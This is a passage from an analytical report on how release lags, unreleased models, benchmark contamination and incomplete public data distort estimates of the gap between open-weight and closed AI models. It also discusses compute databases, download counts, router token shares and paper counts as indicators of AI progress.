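One DeepMind researcher doubted that the company would now publish anything like Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Other companies built on that paper, including OpenAI, which later took the lead from Google with ChatGPT. That history gives companies a reason to keep important new methods secret.

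All these accounts derive from the April 2025 report, so they don't show whether the embargo still applied in 2026. DeepMind was still publishing in May 2026, when it described its AI co-mathematician. The clearest case of withheld research that year was the cryptographic work of Anthropic and OpenAI, which was withheld for security reasons. Less dramatic papers that companies delay for commercial reasons are much harder to count, because outsiders don't know they exist.

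## How do unequal lags distort the measured gap between open and closed models?

Most estimates of the gap between open and closed models compare only release dates, so they are too low if closed labs hold finished models back for longer than open-weight developers do. Recent estimates range from about 2 to about 10 months, depending on the tests, the statistical rule and whether developers could have seen the test questions.

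Two of the estimates below cover only cybersecurity. One is from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the other is from Epoch AI, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | Published | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open and closed models, 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
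| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task that open and closed models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.1 months at release |

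### How Epoch AI arrives at four months

Epoch AI measured the gap for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the open-weight model with the highest ECI as of that day and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap is the time since that date, and the daily gaps average four months.

Epoch AI uses the bootstrap to decide what counts as significantly better. It randomly draws a new set of benchmark scores from the real set, so that some scores appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates every model's ECI. Repeating this many times gives each model a spread of possible ECIs. If the open model has a higher ECI than an older closed model in at least 5% of the repetitions, Epoch AI treats the open model as having caught up.

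This rule favors the open model, since a model that loses 94 times out of 100 still counts as level. If Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap would be six months. Six months is therefore closer to a best guess, and four months is closer to a lower bound.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Its ECI is 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so by the stricter rule it was at least 5 months behind at release. But if K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro and every later leader released before OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex (ECI 155.9, released on 5 February 2026) in 10% of the repetitions, it would be only 2.4 months behind by the 5% rule.

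The 5% rule also shortens the measured gap when an open model has few benchmark scores. Its possible ECIs then spread widely, so its ECI can exceed a much stronger model's 5% of the time.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was 3.5 months, which the headline rounds to three. It made a similar allowance for near ties, so DeepSeek-V2, with an ECI of 125, counted as having caught up with GPT-4, with 126, after about 14 months. But Epoch AI averaged this estimate over capability levels rather than days, and its 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The later estimate of four months is well inside that interval, so the two estimates are only weak evidence that the gap grew.

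### Why the same models can be two or four months apart

A gap measured every day is usually longer than one measured only on release days, because the gap grows until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 2.1 months behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 3.1 months behind, though neither it nor Claude Fable 5.1 had changed. Raschka also gives release-day gaps for earlier open-weight models: 2.3 months for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 4.3 for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.1 for Kimi K3.

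The gap also depends on which open-weight developers the analyst includes. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in early December, was 5.7 months behind the frontier when its weights came out, and nearly 3 months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. An estimate for "open models" in late 2026 therefore mostly describes the best Chinese ones and understates how far behind American open-weight developers were.

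Converting a difference in ability into months requires an assumption about the pace of progress. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that pace, Mozilla's gap of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can:

2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

If closed models doubled their task length every 3.9 months instead, the same difference in ability would equal a gap of only 3.1 months. Faster progress by closed models can therefore shrink the gap in months even when open models are just as far behind in ability.

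Epoch AI's average gap of 8 ECI points is another sign that four months is on the low side. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 8.5 months apart, though OpenAI's pace isn't the pace of the whole frontier.

Comparing such point gaps over several years is difficult. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that judging all past models by one fixed set of benchmarks is a mistake, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. The ECI partly avoids this problem by linking many benchmarks, but new data can change old scores. OpenAI's o3 had an ECI of 144.2 in Epoch AI's October 2025 table and 147.3 in its May 2026 table, while GPT-5 was at 150 in both.

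The trend in the gap can be even less reliable than its size. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a straight line to the shrinking gap on one index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the line reached zero on 3 December. But when Dborin repeated the analysis on 18 of the firm's benchmarks, the average gap was almost flat at just under 5 months. When 3 December came, Raschka found the best open model still 3.1 months behind on another of the firm's indexes.

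### The gap in cybersecurity

AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4 months older. On a simulated company network, where AISI thinks the full 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly 7 months older.

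AISI's range of 4 to 7 months therefore comes mainly from two kinds of test. AISI considers the network attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stops partway lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't sustain such a long task.

CAISI (2026) reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 in July. It found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out 6 months before GLM-5.2, but with cyber skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 was therefore two months closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability.

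AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so open models appeared to be catching up in cybersecurity. Barry's figure of 6 to 7 months in October 2026 seems to contradict this, although the two organisations used different tests. Barry used a cyber version of the ECI, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes an index of this kind, which combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test whether a model can write working attacks.

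Part of the explanation may be a jump at the frontier in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest improvements in cyber capability that AISI had seen. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend. A jump like that doesn't immediately change the gap if it is measured from the best open model back to when closed models reached the same level. But until an open model matches the new level, the measured gap grows by a month every month.

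Another part of the measured gap may come from the late release of GLM-5.3's weights. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi) reports that Z.ai held the weights back while it finished safety work. Cloutier and colleagues were already praising the model's coding on 21 August, but the weights came out only in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count Barry's 6 to 7 months back from October. Counting back from 21 August instead would give roughly 4 to 5 months for the same model and score.

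### Correcting the gap for unequal lags

The apparent gap is the time between the dates on which closed and open developers publicly show the same level of capability. The completion gap is the time between the dates on which they actually reached it. Each developer's completion date is its visibility date minus its observability lag, so

completion gap = (open visibility date − open lag) − (closed visibility date − closed lag)

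The difference between the two visibility dates is the apparent gap, which gives

completion gap = apparent gap + closed lag − open lag

Here are three illustrative cases with Epoch AI's apparent gap of 4 months:

| Case | Apparent gap | Closed lag | Open lag | Completion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed labs hold back longer | 4 months | 3 months | 0.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Both hold back equally long | 4 months | 2 months | 2 months | 4 months |
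| Open developers hold back longer | 4 months | 1 month | 3 months | 2 months |

The top row uses a closed lag of 3 months, which is within the range of the few releases that outsiders can date, and an open lag of half a month, which would be plausible for a developer that posts its weights soon after finishing a model. With these lags, the true gap is 6.5 months, and the published figure is more than a third lower.

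If the lags are equal, they cancel out however long they are. If both groups hid their models for a year, the apparent gap would still be right, although outsiders would learn about both groups' models a year late.

The bottom row shows the reverse of the usual bias. If open developers wait longer than closed ones to release a finished model, they are closer to the frontier than their public releases suggest, and could even be ahead. For example, with an apparent gap of 1 month, a closed lag of 1 month and an open lag of 3 months, the completion gap is −1 month, so the open developer finished first. Some developers have posted weights months after offering the same model as a hosted product, and safety reviews could make this more common.

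Both lags have to start from the same stage of training. Suppose both developers spend 2 months on post-training. If an analyst measured the closed lag from the end of pretraining and the open lag from the end of all training, the closed lag in the top row would become 5 months and the completion gap would become 8.5 months, 2 of which would come only from the mismatched starting points.

Lags distort the trend in the measured gap only when they change, because a constant lag shifts every measurement by the same amount. Suppose open developers stay 6 months behind and always release after half a month, but closed labs start waiting 3 months instead of 1. The apparent gap falls from 5.5 months to 3.5, so open models seem to be catching up when they aren't. A change of about this size could account for much of the narrowing that AISI measured in cybersecurity, though there is no direct evidence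 that it did.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024 and DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, an apparent gap of 6.2 months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the two by training date instead. He dated V3's training to November and December 2024 and called its performance close to that of "US models 7-10 months older".

If DeepSeek finished V3 in late November, his range follows from the equation and his earliest and latest dates for Sonnet:

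| When Sonnet was finished | Apparent gap | Closed lag | Open lag | Completion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late April 2024 | 6.2 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 months | 7 months |
| Late January 2024 | 6.2 months | 4.7 months | 0.9 months | 10 months |

Based on these dates, comparing release dates understates the gap by 0.8 to 3.8 months. The pair adds an insider's statement that implies unequal lags. The agreement doesn't confirm the equation, because the equation is true by definition and the closed lag comes from Amodei's own remark.

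Amodei's wording leaves the end of Sonnet's training uncertain. His date for V3, "November/December", is also vague, since it covers up to two months and he was estimating from outside DeepSeek. If DeepSeek finished V3 at the start of November and Anthropic finished Sonnet in late April, the completion gap was 6.1 months, almost the same as the gap between the release dates. If DeepSeek finished V3 just before its release and Anthropic finished Sonnet in late January, the completion gap was 10.9 months.

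Amodei also had reasons to prefer a large gap. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and his essay argued that people had exaggerated the threat to American AI companies and that the United States should tighten its controls on chip exports to China. An earlier training date for Sonnet makes V3 look more like a normal step in a long fall in costs. His dates could still be right, since as Anthropic's chief executive he was in a good position to know when it trained Sonnet, but nobody outside the company has published dates to check them against.

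It is also unclear whether the two models reached the same level. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, V3 had an ECI of 132.3. That is slightly above the June version of Sonnet used in this comparison (130.0) and slightly below the upgrade Anthropic released in October 2024 (133.6), which was on sale when V3 came out. Amodei wrote that Sonnet was still much better at real-world coding, so V3's release doesn't mark the end of the gap for that skill.

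Meta released an open-weight model near Sonnet's level before V3 came out. Llama 3.1 405B was released on 23 July 2024, 1.1 months after Sonnet, and had an ECI of 128.1. Epoch AI counts the two as level. By that rule, the apparent gap between open and closed models was 1.1 months, not the 6.2 months between Sonnet and V3. The comparison with V3 measures how far DeepSeek was behind Anthropic, which is closer to a comparison between China and the United States than between open and closed models.

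The correction matters more when the apparent gap is short. If Meta released Llama as soon as it was finished, adding Sonnet's estimated lag of 1.7 to 4.7 months would increase Llama's apparent gap from 1.1 months to between 2.8 and 5.8 months. Meta presumably took some time to release Llama too, but its lag isn't public.

### What if followers learn from released models?

The equation holds whatever the developers do, but the completion gap may itself depend on the closed lag. A follower can train on a rival's outputs only once the rival lets people use the model. Copying a new idea is also much easier once the rival has shown that it works. In the extreme case, the follower can't begin until the closed model is public, and then needs a certain catch-up time to finish its own:

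open completion date = closed visibility date + catch-up time

The two gaps then become

apparent gap = catch-up time + open lag

completion gap = catch-up time + closed lag

The apparent gap does not depend on how long closed labs wait before releasing a model. If they wait longer, followers start later by the same amount, so the time between the public releases stays the same.

Suppose the open lag is 0.5 months. An independent follower always reaches a given capability level 6.5 months after the closed lab, while a follower that learns only from released models reaches it 3.5 months after the release.

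| Closed lag | Independent follower: apparent gap | Independent follower: completion gap | Learning from releases: apparent gap | Learning from releases: completion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 months | 6.5 months | 4 months | 4.5 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 6.5 months | 4 months | 6.5 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 6.5 months | 4 months | 9.5 months |

When closed labs wait 3 months before release, the two followers look identical from outside. If closed labs then waited 6 months, the independent follower would seem to have almost caught up. The follower that depends on releases would seem as far behind as before, although it would actually be 3 months further behind. A steady apparent gap therefore doesn't show that the completion gap is steady.

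Real followers are presumably somewhere in between. If each additional month of closed lag delayed them by half a month, it would shrink the apparent gap by half a month and widen the completion gap by the same amount.

Companies and researchers have repeatedly accused Chinese developers of distillation, or training on the outputs of American models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude in this way. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, didn't respond to Axios. DeepSeek has denied that R1's success depended on distillation, and in his essay Amodei explicitly took no position on the reports.

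Z.ai had little time to train GLM-5.2 on GPT-5.5's outputs. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, 1.8 months later. That is short for a new pretraining run but could be enough for further post-training. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models in their tests, whereas CAISI found its cyber skills closer to those of Opus 4.6 and its general ability closer to that of GPT-5.2. If CAISI is right, any distillation from GPT-5.5 didn't transfer most of its abilities.

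Distillation can bring a smaller model close to a larger one on particular benchmarks. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. The 7-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter models kept less of R1's ability, scoring 55.5% and 28.9%.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation can make training several times more efficient across a broad range of abilities, but calls the evidence patchy. One of its examples is the open model Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Olmo 3's developers also used other training methods, so distillation probably accounts for only part of that gain.

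Getting enough text isn't a serious obstacle. Developers can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion from Claude. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Epoch AI cites, thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But he also points out that strong reasoning usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. A follower can't get all of that from another model's answers.

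A rough calculation suggests that followers have advantages besides falling training costs. Epoch AI describes many Chinese and open-weight developers as having about a tenth of the frontier companies' computing power. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling about fourfold a year. With no other advantage, a developer with a tenth of the computing power would have to wait about 20 months for costs to fall tenfold. Measured gaps are much shorter. If the true gap is 6.5 months, falling costs explain a factor of about 2.1 of the tenfold difference, and other advantages must explain the remaining factor of 4.7.

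That is consistent with a several-fold gain from distillation, but it could also come from a developer's own inventions or from using a larger share of its chips for one model. The comparison also mixes a company's total computing power with the amount used for a single model, so the result could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

Followers can also copy an idea quickly without using a rival's outputs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and 4.3 months later DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI hid o1's full chain of reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it from the product.

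For this kind of imitation, the catch-up time can start at the announcement instead of the release. OpenAI announced o3 almost 4 months before customers could use it. Competitors could not train on its outputs during that time, but they knew more reinforcement learning was worth trying.

Even a developer with perfect knowledge of how to build a model needs time to train it. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a new training run might take. A follower that started on release day and posted its weights half a month after finishing would then have an apparent gap of 3.5 months, close to Epoch AI's measured average. But the example doesn't establish that followers work this way, since an independent developer 6.5 months behind would have about the same apparent gap.

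Some evidence counts against pure copying. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which would be strange if they could take working recipes from their rivals. Closed labs can also take ideas from DeepSeek's papers. Copying probably helps keep the apparent gap fairly steady, but we can't separate its effect from that of independent progress using the published dates.

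### Models that never come out

A model that its developer never releases has no visibility date, so a comparison of releases can't include it. The equation can't correct for this either, because no apparent gap can be calculated for that model's level of capability.

Suppose a closed lab finishes a model with an ECI of 170 in January and keeps it for its own researchers. In April it releases a cheaper model with an ECI of 160, which an open developer matches in August, so the apparent gap is 4 months. In December, the open developer releases the first public model with an ECI of 170. Charts of public models show the open developer in the lead, although it reached that level 11 months after the closed lab.

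A delay before a closed model appears on the chart causes only a temporary error, because analysts can later date the model more accurately. They can't make that correction for a model that is never released. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the gap may be too low. For example, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician is in Epoch's table but has no ECI score.

Some models have published results but aren't generally available. Epoch AI could place one of them, Mythos Preview, on its cyber index, but Raschka's comparison excludes such models because they aren't publicly available. Including or excluding them can therefore change the measured gap by months.

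Missing models also affect comparisons between countries. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus, released on 31 March 2026, had an ECI of 149.1, compared with 148.2 for the open-weight Kimi K2.5. Measuring China's progress only by open-weight models would have understated it by 0.9 points. That error is small, but a stronger closed Chinese model could make it much larger.

Withholding models also makes distillation harder, because followers can't collect outputs from a model they can't use. If closed labs keep their best models internal for long, followers that rely on those outputs would fall further behind the internal models, while the gap between public models might barely change.

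### Public and private benchmarks

Release lags cause capabilities to be dated wrongly, but inflated benchmark scores can also distort the measured gap. A developer may accidentally include test questions in the training text, or keep adjusting a model until it does well on a well-known test. The model then appears to match a stronger closed model than it does, so the gap looks too short even if every date is right.

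Benchmarks with private questions are harder to prepare for, and open models do worse on them. In 2026, open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind the closed frontier across nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind across eight private ones. These figures come from about 110 intervals, each measured from when a closed model first passes a certain score on a benchmark to when an open model passes it. Counting only Chinese open models makes almost no difference for releases since July 2024.

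Training for the test may not explain all of that difference. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, so open models might be weaker at that kind of reasoning. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through independent hosting companies, where a faulty installation can lower a model's score. Some of the private tests may also favour closed models, because OpenAI had access to part of the FrontierMath benchmark and testers had to send ARC-AGI questions to closed labs' servers.

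CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro are a clearer example. CAISI found an 8-month gap using its own set of benchmarks, which included private ones. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about 2 months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it checked its installation of the model by reproducing DeepSeek's score on a public science test.

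The results for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 show the pattern on individual tests:

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% |

V4 Pro was level or ahead on these two public tests and 16 to 17 percentage points behind on the two that were harder to prepare for. The tests also cover different subjects, so the table can't prove that DeepSeek trained for the public ones.

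The 6-month difference between CAISI's benchmarks and DeepSeek's is larger than the 2.5-month lag correction in the worked case above, and an analyst may need to correct for both. Private benchmarks show which earlier closed model an open model really matches, but the gap is still measured between release dates. If that gap were 9 months, with a closed lag of 3 months and an open lag of 0.5 months, the completion gap would be 11.5 months. If poor hosting had also made the open model look 2 months weaker than it was, the completion gap would be 9.5 months.

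## Which other outside indicators are skewed, and in which direction?

Most public indicators of AI progress make the leading closed labs look weaker than they are, because they depend on things those labs can withhold, such as compute figures, finished models and research papers. Open-weight developers publish more of these, so they look stronger by comparison.

| Indicator | Who appears early | Who appears late or never | Usual error |
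|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute databases | Open-weight developers that publish model and data sizes | Most closed labs since August 2025 | Frontier compute looks too low |
| Counts of notable models | Well-known companies | Academic groups late, secret models never | Recent counts are too low |
| Downloads and derivatives | Developers of small open-weight models | Closed models never | Small, popular models look too important |
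| Tokens on public routers | Developers of cheap or free models | Closed labs' direct customers never | Use of closed models looks too low |
| Paper counts | Academic groups | Corporate research late or never | Groups that publish a lot look too far ahead |

### Training-compute databases

Forecasters like compute figures because larger training runs have generally produced stronger models. But Epoch AI has a figure for only 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its main database, or 38%. The table behind its estimate of the open-closed gap shows where the holes are. These are the models in it dated from January 2025 to May 2026, with duplicate entries merged:

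| Group | Models | With a compute figure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight | 34 | 24 | 71% |
| American open-weight | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| Chinese closed | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| American closed | 58 | 5 | 9% |

Two of the groups are very small, but the divide is clearly between open and closed models rather than between China and the United States.

Even the few training compute estimates for closed models are very uncertain. Epoch AI labels its estimates for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max "Speculative", meaning they could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. Its estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁸.

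No American closed model released after GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025, has a compute figure. The ten later figures in the table are all for Chinese models, nine of them open-weight. The largest figure for 2026 is DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10²⁴, about a fiftieth of Grok 4's. A line through the largest known values would show frontier compute falling by 98% in nine months, mostly because of a change in which developers' figures are available.

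Some of the fall could be real, because newer flagships don't always use more compute. GPT-5's estimated compute is about a sixth of GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI released less than six months earlier. Because the later entries are blank, the table is consistent with either a modest fall or a large rise.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Epoch AI's data and concludes that training compute has kept rising. But its charts end in 2025, and the three largest figures for that year all date from February to July, so a yearly chart hides the break. The report says it can't fully substantiate its comparison of American and Chinese compute, because American developers haven't reported theirs. Disclosure also worsened in 2025, when the average company's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40, with major gaps on compute, according to Stanford HAI.

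### Counts of notable models

A model is notable in Epoch AI's database if it advanced the state of the art, collected over 1,000 citations, had over a million monthly users, cost over a million dollars to develop or was historically important. Stanford HAI used this list to count 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China in 2025.

A closed model can qualify without any technical disclosure, so the count covers closed labs better than a compute database does. An unreleased model can also qualify if its developer publishes results, but a secret one can't. Academic models often depend on citations to qualify, and those take years to build up. This delay and the cost of large training runs may be why the list had one academic model for 2025 and 87 from industry.

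The count gives every model the same weight. Alibaba had 11 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic had 7, but Anthropic's best model that year had an ECI of 149.9, compared with 145.8 for Alibaba's. A country can therefore gain on this indicator by releasing more models without getting closer to the frontier.

### Downloads and derivative models

Download counts cover only open-weight models, since closed models can't be downloaded. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025 and reached 1.15 billion by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models.

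A "download" is any request to the server that holds the model's files. A script that fetches a small model every night for a software test adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that copies a large model once and serves a million customers from it adds one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of all downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as the combined total for six other companies, including OpenAI and Moonshot.

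Lambert and Brand also compared each model's downloads with a target for its age and size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had roughly 17 to 20 times its target, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 fell well short of theirs. The raw totals therefore reflect Alibaba's range of small models more than demand for the strongest Chinese ones. An error in the other direction comes from omitting downloads on other platforms, such as China's ModelScope, which understates the use of Chinese models.

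Old models also distort download totals. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that outdated software kept downloading models from before 2023 that hardly anyone used. The study counted one download per user per day, and only if the model was less than a year old. On that basis, American models had 27.5% of downloads since 2020 and Chinese models 6.3%. For models created in the year to August 2025, the shares were 15.8% and 17.1%, a change that an all-time total alone would hide.

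Derivatives are models made by adapting another model, for instance by fine-tuning it. Making one takes more effort than downloading a model, so derivatives should be better evidence of real interest, but Lambert and Brand attribute a jump in Qwen derivatives in June 2024 mostly to spam. Derivatives are also weak evidence of what a developer is doing now. Meta's Llama still accounted for about 10% of new derivatives in early 2026, after a year with few releases, and by April Meta's newest flagship was closed.

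### Token use on public routers

A router such as OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many different models and publishes how many tokens each model processes. Its figures appear within days and include closed models, but they cover only the router's customers, so they leave out anyone who uses ChatGPT or buys directly from Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data, partly because it overrepresents models that customers can't easily reach through an API elsewhere.

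News reports often drop this qualification. *Chinese AI models overtake U.S. rivals in global token usage* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, is based on one week of OpenRouter's rankings. MiniMax's M2.5 came first with about 1.7 trillion tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, wasn't in the top three, although it scored nearly 8 ECI points higher than M2.5.

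Price explains much of the difference. Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending, according to Fortune (2026). Its customers were therefore paying about seven times as much per token as everyone else, presumably because they thought the answers were worth the price. Free offers can shift token counts even faster, without any change in capabilities. Sinolytics, a consultancy, reports that free access to a Tencent model and an Nvidia model drove a jump of about 150% in weekly tokens.

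Some published usage shares exclude closed models. Lambert and Brand put the Chinese share of tokens at 72.7% in January 2026, but they counted only tokens from the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter. The figure is therefore a very poor estimate of the Chinese share of all AI use.

### Paper counts

Stanford HAI finds that China leads the world in the number of AI papers and in citations, and that it produced 41 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. The same report puts the United States well ahead in notable models. Both can be true because academic groups publish most of what they learn and companies train nearly all the notable models.

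Paper counts overstate the position of countries and groups that publish freely, because closed labs may embargo a paper for six months or keep a method secret and never publish it. They have also become a worse measure of research effort since AI tools made papers much quicker to write. Citation rankings avoid some of that problem, but they are slow; the newest year in Stanford HAI's 2026 ranking is 2024.

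### Figures that are missing because of what they would show

If figures are missing at random, a trend line is less certain because it rests on fewer points, but its slope isn't biased. The slope is biased if developers withhold figures because they are large.

Suppose three labs double their compute every year and publish the figure only for training runs below 10 units:

| Year | Actual compute | Published compute | Actual average | Published average |
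|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 4, 8 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 4, 8, 16 | 4, 8 | 9.3 | 6 |
| 3 | 8, 16, 32 | 8 | 18.7 | 8 |

The actual average quadruples while the published average rises by only 70%, and the largest published value stays the same. Adding more labs that follow the same rule wouldn't correct this.

Reported parameter counts are probably skewed too, toward low values. They have stayed near one trillion for three years, and Stanford HAI thinks this understates the real growth, because several of the most resource-intensive models have no published count. This skew can arise without developers deliberately hiding large numbers, because the labs with the most chips are also the most secretive. A lab with an unusually cheap training run, such as DeepSeek with V3, also has a good reason to publish the figure, which pulls the known values down further.

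### The most recent months are always incomplete

Right truncation occurs when a dataset is missing recent cases because nobody has reported them yet. Suppose developers release 20 models every month, and a database contains half of them by the end of the month, 80% a month later and all of them after two months. At the end of June, it lists 20 models for April, 16 for May and 10 for June, so releases seem to have halved even though the rate is constant.

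Counts of notable models show how large this effect can be. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024. The next year's edition counted 50 and 30 for 2025 and called this a decline in both countries. Its revised counts for 2024 must therefore have been above 50 for the United States and above 30 for China, more than double China's original count. The Next Web (2026) compared the 30 with the original 15 and reported that China's output had doubled in 2025, although the revised data showed a fall.

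The 2025 figures have also risen. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the web page for the same chapter, now gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China. It doesn't explain the change, but the increase probably comes from late additions. Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks and picks up others in occasional literature reviews. This process should undercount lesser-known developers most at first, which fits the 2024 revision. The 2025 revision, however, raised both countries' figures by almost the same proportion, so the comparison between them barely changed.

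Capabilities are also subject to right truncation. If closed labs wait three months to release what they finish and open-weight developers wait two weeks, an observer at the end of June can see nothing that closed labs have finished since the end of March, but nearly everything that open-weight developers have. The comparison between them is therefore least fair for the latest quarter.

### Releases come in bunches

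Companies like to release models around conferences or in response to a rival, so release dates can cluster even when labs finish their models at a steady pace. Suppose three labs finish models on 1 March, 20 March and 8 April, each a little better than the last, and release all three on 10 April, after lags of 40, 21 and 2 days. A chart of release dates would show no progress in March and three improvements on one day in April.

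Release dates cluster. In Epoch AI's table, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both came out on 5 February 2026, and DeepSeek V4 followed GPT-5.5 by a day in April. These clusters don't prove that anyone timed a release to match a rival's, because the table has 58 American closed models over about 17 months, and random release days would produce about three same-day pairs among them. A growth rate calculated over a few weeks depends heavily on whether such a cluster falls inside the window, whatever caused it.

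### How these errors affect early warning

An indicator based on open releases can look up to date while missing the frontier. Suppose a government relied on the compute table and planned to act once the largest known training run passed 10²⁷ operations. It would have received new figures as recently as April 2026, all far below the threshold. But as long as the entries for American closed models stayed blank, no run at those labs could have triggered a response, however large.

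An indicator based on closed products has a different weakness. It can stay flat for months while labs hold their models back, then jump when one of them appears. The highest ECI was 150.0 when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. It rose only to 150.2 with GPT-5 Pro in October, then to 153.5 when Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Someone watching in early November could have concluded that progress had stalled. By then Google almost certainly had a version of Gemini 3 Pro, so at least part of the improvement had already happened out of sight. (The uncertainty ranges for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap, so the step may also be smaller than it looks.)

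An observer who mistook the flat months for a slowdown may then mistake the jump at release for a sudden acceleration, although steady progress with one long release delay would produce the same chart. For warning purposes, mistaking the flat months for a slowdown is the worse error, because it encourages people to relax just when an unreleased model is ahead of everything they can see.

### When release dates are the right dates

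Many of these indicators are still useful, because many questions are about what is widely available. A hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers needs to know when the weights were released, which outsiders know exactly, rather than when the developer finished the model. Lambert and Brand set out to measure adoption, and most of the problems above arise when people use adoption data like theirs to judge who has the best model.

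| Question | Date that matters | Indicator that helps |
|---|---|---|
| When could anyone run a capability without the developer's permission? | Release of the weights | Test scores of open-weight models |
| Which models are people building on? | Upload of the derivative | Derivative counts with spam removed |
| Which models do price-conscious programmers choose? | Day of use | Router tokens |
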